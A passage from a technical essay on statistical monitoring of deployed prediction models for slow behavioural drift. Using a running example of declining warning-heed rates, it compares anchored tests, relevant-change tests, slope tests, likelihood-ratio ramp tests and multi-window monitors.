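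Looking only at untreated patients does not solve the problem, because it leaves a fifth of the data in the first period and none in the second. Even in the first period, clinicians probably chose not to treat the patients who looked least ill, so these patients' risk would be lower than the whole group's.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that a monitor needs a causal target. For its example, a model of unplanned readmission within 30 days, the monitor should estimate how often patients would have been readmitted under a stated course of care, rather than how often they were readmitted. The choice of target determines which data are usable and what the analyst must assume. An analyst using ordinary records must assume that they include everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. Data from an intervention,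 such as randomly choosing which patients get the extra care, remove the need for that assumption, but withholding care may be unethical.

If clinicians start to rely on something the records don't include, the estimate from ordinary records becomes biased, and the records may not show it. A small randomised group gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. With 200 untreated patients a year and a risk of 40%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a rise of 8 points would be only a little over two standard errors.

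### Detecting drift that predictions cause

Gower-Winter and colleagues ask instead whether a model is causing the drift. They call drift performative if a model's predictions induce it and intrinsic otherwise. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, works like a controlled experiment.

- It divides the cases into bands by the value of one input, for example income in loan applications, and gives alternate bands opposite predictions, whatever the model would have said.
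- After a set number of cases, the trial length, it swaps the predictions between the bands.
- For each trial it compares the first cases with the last and calculates how the density of cases changed where the predictions were right and where they were wrong.
- After many trials, it tests whether the two sets of changes differ.

If approving people in one income band encourages more of them to apply, their share of applicants should grow while the band has the favourable prediction and stop growing after the swap. Intrinsic drift should not depend on the swaps.

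Most of the experiments used artificial streams of 100,000 cases with trials of 1,000, and were repeated 50 times. In these streams, a prediction of the right kind made similar cases more common. The method detected drift better when trials were longer and effects were stronger. When there was no performative drift, it gave a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe this as low, but they had set the test's false-alarm probability at 1%.

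For comparison, they ran two ordinary detectors alongside a simple classifier whose predictions caused drift. ADWIN, which they treat as a detector of changes in the inputs, found the drift reliably at all but the weakest setting. DDM, which monitors errors, missed it in every scenario because the feedback made the cases easier to classify, so errors either fell or stayed the same. ADWIN cannot distinguish drift caused by the model from other drift.

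The method makes demanding assumptions, including that people react within a trial and that intrinsic drift is not synchronised with the trials. A group of cases that slowly moves from one band to another before a trial ends can cause a false alarm or a miss. The drift must also still be under way, because the distribution stops changing once the population settles into a stable state. Detection had already begun to drop when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases, because the classifier drove the population towards that state.

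Gower-Winter and colleagues added performative drift to three real datasets because they had no real dataset in which it was known to occur. Detection was nearly perfect on the water quality and loan data, except at the weakest setting. It failed completely on the credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases are fraudulent.

Trial length is the main obstacle when adaptation is slow. In the running example, with 1,000 warnings a day, a trial of 1,000 cases lasts one day. If people took 60 days to respond, each trial would have to last 60 days, and 100 trials would take more than 16 years. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would mean withholding some warnings that people need. A permanent comparison group is slower to set up but easier to justify.

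### Outcomes that arrive late

The calculations so far assume that the operator learns at once whether someone heeded a warning. Often the operator has to wait weeks to find out. A hospital, for example, has to wait 30 days to confirm that a patient wasn't readmitted in that time.

If every outcome arrives 30 days late, a monitor signals 30 days later than it otherwise would. On the running example's ramp, this delay uses up only 0.3 points of tolerance. Delay matters more when the decline is fast. In the earlier habituation example, the heed rate fell to 80% on day 108. With outcomes 90 days late, the latest figure available that day would be from day 18, when the rate was still 86.9%.

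The delay does more harm when it differs between good and bad outcomes. Suppose the system logs a heeded warning immediately but logs a warning as ignored only after 30 days without a response. An operator who calculates the heed rate from the outcomes logged so far for the past 60 days' warnings will count every heeded warning but only the older half of the ignored ones. If the true rate is 80%, the operator will get 88.9%, which would cause little concern if the model was verified at 90%.

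To avoid this, the monitor should group warnings by issue date and score each group only when all its outcomes are due. This delays the figures but removes the bias.

### Outcomes that never arrive

When outcomes are not recorded, a monitor can track only a model's inputs. It misses changes in how people respond to the same inputs, and its alarms are ambiguous. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses age and recent page visits to predict whether a customer will leave. If the customers' ages change, the monitor gives the same alarm whether or not the link between age and leaving has also changed.

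Partial records can be worse than none because people may mistake them for reliable data. Suppose people heed 90% of warnings and record their response to half of all warnings, whether or not they heeded them. The recorded heed rate is then also 90%. Over the following years, the true rate falls to 80% and people become less willing to admit ignoring a warning. If they still record half of the warnings they heed but only 22% of those they ignore, the recorded rate remains 90%.

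The only visible sign is a drop in the number of records, from 500 a day to about 444. The drop is 3.5 daily standard deviations, so a chart of the daily count would easily detect it if it were sudden, and a chart with a fixed reference would also detect it if it were slow. But the true heed rate can't be worked out from the drop. When half the outcomes are missing and 90% of the recorded ones are good, the true rate could be anywhere between 45% and 95%.

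The operator can narrow that range only by collecting the missing outcomes. One way is to pick 50 warnings a day at random and find out what happened in each case from equipment logs or a supervisor, rather than from the person who received the warning. A month of this gives 1,500 outcomes and a standard error of about 0.8 points, enough to detect a fall of 3 points from the verified 90%. This works only if the operator follows up every case in the random sample, including the ones that are hard to trace.

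## Monitors designed for slow change

An operator can get reliable outcomes by following up a random sample of warnings. The statistic the operator chooses to calculate from those outcomes largely determines how much of the tolerance a slow drift uses up before it triggers an alarm.

### Comparing the present with the verified rate

An anchored test compares recent behaviour with the rate measured at verification and signals when the gap reaches a set share of the tolerance. In the running example, the operator averages the last 28 days each morning and subtracts the result from 90%. The test signals when the difference reaches 5 points, half of the tolerance.

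On the ramp, a 28-day average trails the true heed rate by 13.5 days. Without noise, the average would fall to the 85% alarm threshold on day 514. Because the operator checks daily, a run of low days usually triggers the alarm earlier, around day 500. The heed rate reaches the 80% limit on day 1,000, which leaves the operator about 500 days to respond.

The same test with other shares of the tolerance gives these results, ignoring noise.

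| Share of tolerance | Alarm level | Day of the alarm | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 114 | 886 |
| 25% | 87.5% | 264 | 736 |
| 50% | 85% | 514 | 486 |
| 75% | 82.5% | 764 | 236 |

Noise hardly affects the choice of share. When behaviour is stable, the 28-day average has a standard deviation of 0.18 points, so even a one-point fall is more than five standard deviations. The share must instead be large enough that harmless changes don't set off the monitor. For example, a one-point dip every summer would set off the 10% version every year but not the 25% version.

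The upper limit depends on how long a remedy takes and how fast behaviour might change in the meantime. Suppose retraining everybody takes 120 days, and the operator wants to be able to handle a decline of 0.05 points a day. After the true rate crosses the alarm level, the average takes 13.5 days to show it and retraining takes another 120, during which the rate falls a further 6.7 points. The alarm must therefore be set to go off after a fall of no more than 3.3 points, a third of the tolerance.

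### Tests for relevant changes

Statisticians have a formal version of the anchored test. In the usual approach, the null hypothesis (the assumption that a test can reject) is that nothing has changed. Dette and Wied (2014), in *Detecting relevant changes in time series models*, point out two faults in this approach. With enough data, the test will detect any change, however small. When it detects none, it does not control the chance that it has missed one.

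Dette and Wied test the null hypothesis that a change is no larger than a stated size Δ, so a rejection means that the change exceeds Δ, not merely that it exists. They add that swapping the null and alternative hypotheses lets an analyst conclude that a change is small, with a known probability of error.

The choice between these two versions matters for a safety argument because it determines whether the alarm comes before or after the failure. Suppose Δ is the full tolerance of 10 points, and the operator tests the 28-day average with a 5% chance of error at each test.

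| Null hypothesis | Alarm when the average is | Day, 1,000 warnings a day | Day, 100 warnings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fall is 10 points or less | low enough to reject it | 1,053 | 1,138 |
| The fall is 10 points or more | too low to reject it | 974 | 889 |

In the first row, the operator assumes that the safety argument holds until the data disprove it, so the alarm comes after the limit. In the second, the operator has to keep proving that the argument holds and raises the alarm when the proof fails. Having less data delays the first alarm and brings the second forward, and the earlier alarm is the right response to knowing less. An operator who prefers the first version can still get an early alarm, on about day 549, by setting Δ at half the tolerance.

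Dette and Wied's own procedure underestimates the change on a ramp because it assumes a single abrupt break. It measures how far the running total of the data strays from a straight line, then calculates the size of the break that would explain the difference. On a ramp, the best-fitting break is in the middle of the record, and its estimated size is √0.4, or about 63%, of the true fall. After 1,000 days, the procedure would estimate a change of 6.3 points instead of 10.

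Later work drops the assumption of a single break. Dette and Wu (2019), in *Detecting Relevant Changes in the Mean of Nonstationary Processes*, test whether a mean stays within a threshold of its initial value at all times. Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, compare the average over a baseline period with the average over every later window, of every length above a minimum. For a window of c observations, the score is

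√c × |baseline average − window average| − √(2 ln(ne/c)) − √c × Δ,

where n is the length of the record and e is the base of natural logarithms. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the highest score is large enough relative to the noise. The middle term is a penalty that is bigger for short windows. There are far more separate short windows than long ones, so one of them is more likely to look extreme by chance.

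With Δ at 5 points, the highest-scoring window on the ramp covers roughly the last two thirds of the time since the rate passed 85%. If the penalty and the critical value total about four standard errors, the test would reject on about day 590, with a window of about two months. The plain anchored test signals earlier because it does not require evidence that the fall exceeds 5 points.

Bastian and Dette simulated a mean that oscillated while it rose, with noise of 0.5 and a threshold Δ of 1. When the largest deviation exceeded Δ by 0.45, their better test detected it in 86.6% of runs with 200 observations, compared with 0.2% for an earlier method by Bücher and colleagues. When the excess was only 0.13, their test's detection rate was 5.5% with 200 observations and 15.4% with 1,000. The earlier method did better at small excesses with 1,000 independent observations, so the new test's advantage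 is greatest when data are scarce.

The method also gives the smallest Δ that the test doesn't reject, which tells the operator how large a change the data support. For July minimum temperatures at Australian weather stations, compared with the average up to 1950, this value was 1.52°C in Melbourne and 0.17°C in Hobart. An operator could report a fall in heed rate the same way, as "a fall of at least so many points", without choosing a threshold first. But the test is for a finished record, and repeating it every day as the record grows would produce more false alarms than the stated 5%.

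### Slope tests

A slope test fits a straight line to the daily heed rates and signals when the line falls significantly. With n days of data and a daily standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ × √(12/n³).

In the running example, σ is 0.95 points and the true slope is 0.01 points a day. The slope equals three standard errors after about 99 days, by which time the heed rate has fallen by one point. Because the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(3/2), where n is the number of days, a ramp half as steep needs 157 days and one a tenth as steep needs 460. A slope test needs no baseline, so a badly measured verification rate doesn't affect it.

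The test also takes no account of the size of the change, so it signals on declines that would never threaten the safety argument. Suppose the heed rate varies smoothly over the year, by 1.5 points between the best week and the worst. A line fitted to 99 days during the steepest part of the seasonal fall would slope down by 0.012 points a day, which is steeper than the ramp and 3.6 standard errors from zero, so the test would probably signal every year. A decline of 0.01 points a day that stops for good after 100 days would look the same as the first 100 days of the ramp, although it uses only a tenth of the tolerance.

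The opposite mistake, raising no alarm after behaviour has passed the limit, is more dangerous. In the habituation example, the heed rate falls to the 80% limit on day 108 and then levels off at 78%. Behaviour has nearly stopped changing by day 180, so a slope test on the next 99 days would find a decline of about one standard error and raise no alarm, even though the argument failed more than two months before the test period began.

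An operator can use a slope to estimate when behaviour will reach the limit. On day 500 of the ramp the heed rate is 85%, and at 0.01 points a day it will take another 500 days to fall the remaining 5 points. A line fitted to the last 99 days estimates this time poorly, with a range of two standard errors either side running from 280 to more than 2,000 days. Fitting the line to all 500 days narrows the range to between 470 and 535 days, provided the decline has been linear. Using the slope with the anchored test is more useful than using either alone, because the operator then knows both how fast behaviour is changing and how far it has moved.

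### Likelihood-ratio tests for a ramp

The CUSUM chart adds up evidence for a sudden shift of one particular size. A likelihood-ratio test for a ramp adds up evidence for a shift that grows. If the drift began j days ago, today's expected shortfall is δ_j = 0.0105 × j daily standard deviations, and today's shortfall z adds

δ_j × z − δ_j²/2

to the evidence. A bad day counts for little in the first week after the supposed start of the drift and for much more three months later. Since nobody knows the starting date, the test calculates the sum for every possible date and signals when the largest sum reaches a threshold.

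Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, worked out how fast such a test can be when behaviour keeps changing after the drift begins. They define a growth function g(n), the evidence that n observations are expected to provide. For a sudden shift, g grows in proportion to n. For the ramp it grows with n³, because the days are not only more numerous but also more informative:

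g(n) ≈ 0.0105² × n³/6.

As false alarms become rarer, the worst-case average delay of any procedure is provably at least about the number of days g takes to reach the logarithm of the mean time between false alarms. The likelihood-ratio test provably achieves this delay, even when it considers only recent starting dates, if the range of dates is long enough.

For one false alarm in 940 days, the logarithm is 6.85 and the formula gives 72 days. That figure is only a rough guide, since an ordinary CUSUM with a threshold of 5 takes a little under 60 days on the same ramp. The theorem describes the limit of very rare false alarms, and one in 940 days is far from that limit.

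Reducing false alarms from one every 940 days to one every 100 years lengthens the detection delay on the ramp by only about 15%, to 83 days, because the delay grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. For a sudden shift of one standard deviation, the classical bound on the delay that Xie and colleagues give grows with the logarithm itself, so the same reduction lengthens the delay by 53%, from about 14 days to 21. An operator who worries mainly about slow drift can therefore set a strict limit on false alarms with little added delay.

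The theorem requires evidence to accumulate faster than the logarithm of the number of observations. A ramp easily meets this condition, but a change that fades may not. For example, if people's attention lapses and then recovers, with the shortfall shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, the evidence grows too slowly for the guarantee to apply.

The test has to keep old data, whereas a CUSUM needs only its running total. Liang and colleagues give an example with three observations in which the most likely starting point moves backwards in time when the third arrives. The running total had already discarded that earlier starting point at the second observation. The range of starting dates the test searches has to be at least as long as the expected delay, which is about 72 days on the ramp and about 330 days on a ramp a tenth as steep.

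Liang and colleagues first assume that the analyst knows exactly how behaviour changes after the onset. If the analyst knows only the general form, the test can search over unknown quantities, such as the slope, and still reach the same limiting delay. In both versions, the analyst must know the distribution before the change. For new COVID-19 cases in US counties, Liang and colleagues estimated that distribution from the previous 20 days. That is enough for a wave that multiplies cases within weeks, but 20 days of warnings would leave an error of about 0.2 points in the heed rate.

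### A model with gradual change built in

*A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) starts from the weakness already seen in moving references. A method that re-estimates normal behaviour while looking for a change can absorb the early part of a gradual transition into its estimate, and then signal late or not at all.

Browne's model treats drift as a state that a process can enter and leave. The mean of the process stays constant in one state and moves by a roughly constant amount at each step in another. The program keeps many guesses, called particles, about which state the process is in, when it entered that state and how fast it is moving. After each observation, the program favours the particles that predicted it well. It signals when the particles in which the state has changed outnumber the others by a set ratio, such as 19 to 1.

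In Browne's main simulation, the mean stayed constant for 25 steps, fell by 0.04 standard deviations per step for 100 steps, and then levelled off. That slope is nearly four times that of the running example. Over 30 trials, Browne's model signalled the start of the decline after 22 or 23 steps on average, depending on its threshold. A version that allowed only sudden jumps took 60 to 65 steps, and an established Bayesian method that re-estimates behaviour as it goes took 53 to 61. Browne's model also signalled the end of the decline, 30 to 36 steps after it occurred, but the other two never did.

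The comparison favours the new model, however. Browne gave it the true starting mean and noise, the average length of each state, and the slope to within about 10%. The jump model assumed a drop in the mean from 1 to 0.8, but data from a falling mean don't fit 0.8 better than 1 until the mean passes 0.9 at step 50, so the jump model could hardly have signalled much sooner than it did.

Browne also left out a chart with a fixed reference. Interpolating between the run lengths given earlier for CUSUM charts under a steady trend suggests that a chart with about one false alarm per 1,730 observations would detect a drift of this slope after about 25 steps. That is almost as fast as the new model, and the chart needs no information about the slope. Much of the new model's advantage over the established Bayesian method therefore probably comes from keeping the original mean fixed. Browne's model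 is more useful when the operator also needs to know how fast the drift is or whether it has stopped.

### Several windows at once

No single window is best for every speed of change. Bastian and Dette prove a version of this for estimating when a change happened, where long windows help with smooth changes and short ones with sudden changes. A monitor can avoid choosing one window by running several together.

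An operator could compare the averages of the last 1, 7, 28 and 90 days with the fixed 90% and raise an alarm when any of them falls 3.3 standard errors below it. The four checks together would give a false alarm about once every 1,000 days. The table shows how long each check would take to raise an alarm if there were no noise.

| Window | Fall needed | Sudden fall of 5 points | Sudden fall of 1 point | Ramp of 0.01 points a day | Ramp of 0.001 points a day |
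|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.1 points | 1 day | never | 314 days | 3,131 days |
| 7 days | 1.2 points | 2 days | never | 122 days | 1,187 days |
| 28 days | 0.59 points | 4 days | 17 days | 73 days | 606 days |
| 90 days | 0.33 points | 6 days | 30 days | 77 days | 375 days |

The combination is as fast as the fastest window in each column. It adds little delay on the ramp. A single 28-day window with the same overall false-alarm rate would need a limit of about 2.8 standard errors and would signal in about 64 days, compared with 73 for the combination.

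A CUSUM does something similar, because its total equals the largest sum of evidence over all possible starting days. But its allowance can make it miss a small fall, whereas a long enough window will eventually detect any fall that lasts.

### What these monitors cost

All the designs except the slope test depend on a fixed reference, so they have the problems described earlier. How serious these problems are depends on the size of the change the design is meant to find. A baseline error of 0.3 points shifts the half-tolerance alarm by only 30 days out of about 500, whereas it would trigger the 90-day window by itself about half the time. Collecting more data later does not correct a baseline error, because the error enters every comparison.

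Monitoring theory usually assumes that behaviour was stable during the baseline period. *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) calls this the "noncontamination assumption". Verifying a model on new users violates it, because their responses are falling fastest then. Drift that starts right after verification is also hard to detect with methods that search the whole record for the best place to split it. According to *Open-end nonparametric sequential change-point detection based on the retrospective CUSUM statistic* (2020), such a method should be more powerful than a recent rival unless the change comes at the very beginning of monitoring.

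A baseline also becomes outdated. After five years, a company may have replaced its equipment and half its staff, so comparing the current figure with the original 90% no longer isolates the effect of drift. The safety argument still depends on a minimum of 80%, though, so the comparison with that limit remains valid even when the cause of a fall is unclear.

The length of monitoring affects the threshold. Open-end monitoring continues indefinitely if nothing changes, and closed-end monitoring stops at a date fixed in advance. *Online Detection of Changes in Moment-Based Projections* (2023) sets the monitoring period as a multiple of the baseline's length and chooses the threshold to cap the chance of a false alarm over that period. In the running example, a 28-day window with a 5% chance of any false alarm in 1,000 days needs a limit of about 3.6 standard errors and signals on day 79 of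 the ramp. Closed-end monitoring suits a safety argument that has a date for re-verification, but the re-verification has to happen on time because monitoring stops then.

When monitoring has no end date, the total computation can keep growing without a fixed limit. In *Online Change-Point Monitoring for Object-valued Time Series* (2026), each update takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the history. That is trivial for 1,000 days of daily totals, but if the operator updates after every warning, the millionth update takes on the order of a million steps. Daily totals are enough for the designs described here, but the operator has to keep them separately for each kind of warning, site and level of experience, and choose those groups at the start.

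Removing the effects of seasons and other shared influences takes the most resources. Comparing each month with the same month in the verification year helps only with seasons that repeat exactly. A group of people who rarely receive warnings, like the comparison groups in the advertising study, also accounts for influences that don't repeat. With 50 warnings a day to such a group, the difference between the two 28-day averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is precise enough to detect a 5-point fall but not a 1-point fall. If each member gets one warning every four weeks, the group needs 1,400 people.

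For serious hazards, the method may be unacceptable because it withholds warnings from that many people. Habituation depends on a person's own exposure, but the comparison group may also learn a trick for satisfying a rule from colleagues. The difference between the groups would then stay small while both moved away from the verified model.

### Adapting instead of detecting

An alternative to detecting drift is to re-estimate the heed rate continually, which requires no alarm threshold. The retraining experiments by Gower-Winter and colleagues support this approach for prediction.

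Much of the literature on detection is also about when to refit a model. *Online Detection of Changes in Moment-Based Projections* treats an alarm as a signal to refit, as its subtitle, "When to Retrain Deep Learners or Update Portfolios?", suggests. Dette and Wied look only for "relevant" changes, those above a threshold, partly because after a small change the gain from a new forecasting model may be less than the cost of switching to it. That reason for a threshold disappears if refitting costs nothing.

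Updating the estimate of current behaviour, whether by continual adaptation or scheduled retraining, doesn't show that the safety argument still holds. Somebody still has to compare the new estimate with the requirement, and that comparison is an anchored test. So continual adaptation can replace the part of a monitor that estimates current behaviour, but not the fixed limit.

An adaptive system can tolerate more drift if its designers prove in advance that it is safe across a range of behaviour. Suppose they show that it is safe at any heed rate from 70% to 95%, provided it issues its warnings earlier when the rate is lower. The system can then adjust as people change, and it tolerates a fall from 90% to 70% instead of to 80%. The designers still have to set an alarm at the edge of the range and check that people respond to the earlier warnings as assumed in the proof, since more or earlier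 warnings may speed up habituation.

### Testing a monitor before use

The benchmarks described earlier cover the equivalent of hours or weeks, so an operator who wants to know how a monitor handles years of slow change has to test it directly. One way is to add a slow decline to a long record of real responses from a period when behaviour was stable.

The operator lowers a 90% heed rate by x points by changing each heeded warning in the record to an ignored one with probability x/90, and increases x by a fixed amount each day. Starting the decline on many different dates exposes the monitor to holidays, busy periods and ordinary noise. For each run, the operator notes what share of the tolerated decline had occurred when the alarm came. The operator also runs the monitor on the unaltered record to count the alarms that occur without the added decline.

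The table compares how four monitor designs would respond to declines at different speeds, ignoring noise and seasons. Each figure is how many of the 10 points of tolerance the decline had used when the alarm went off. "Too late" means the rate had already fallen past 80%.

| Fall per day | Days until the limit | Adjacent 28-day windows | 99-day slope test | Anchored test at half the tolerance | Four windows, fixed reference |
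|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | 10,000 | no alarm | no alarm | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 points | 1,000 | no alarm | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 points | 100 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 points | 20 | too late | 4.5 | too late | 3.0 |

Testing the monitors at only one rate of decline would have been misleading. At 0.1 points a day, the adjacent windows use less of the tolerance than the anchored test, but they miss both slower declines. The slope test misses the slowest decline because its window is too short, although a longer one would find it. The anchored test is reliable at the two slowest rates, leaves only 36 days at 0.1 points a day, and fails at 0.5 because the 28-day average responds too slowly.

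The four windows do best in every row, but the table leaves out harmless changes. On a real record, the 28-day window would signal about 17 days into every one-point summer dip, while the anchored test would not signal at all. An operator could run both, looking for a cause when the windows signal and requiring a new verification when the anchored test does.

Random flipping is an easy test because it spreads the decline evenly over all warnings. Real habituation may be concentrated in the people who get the most warnings, and gaming may be concentrated at sites where someone has found a trick. The operator should therefore repeat the runs with the decline confined to one site or one kind of warning, and measure the tolerance used in that group as well as overall.
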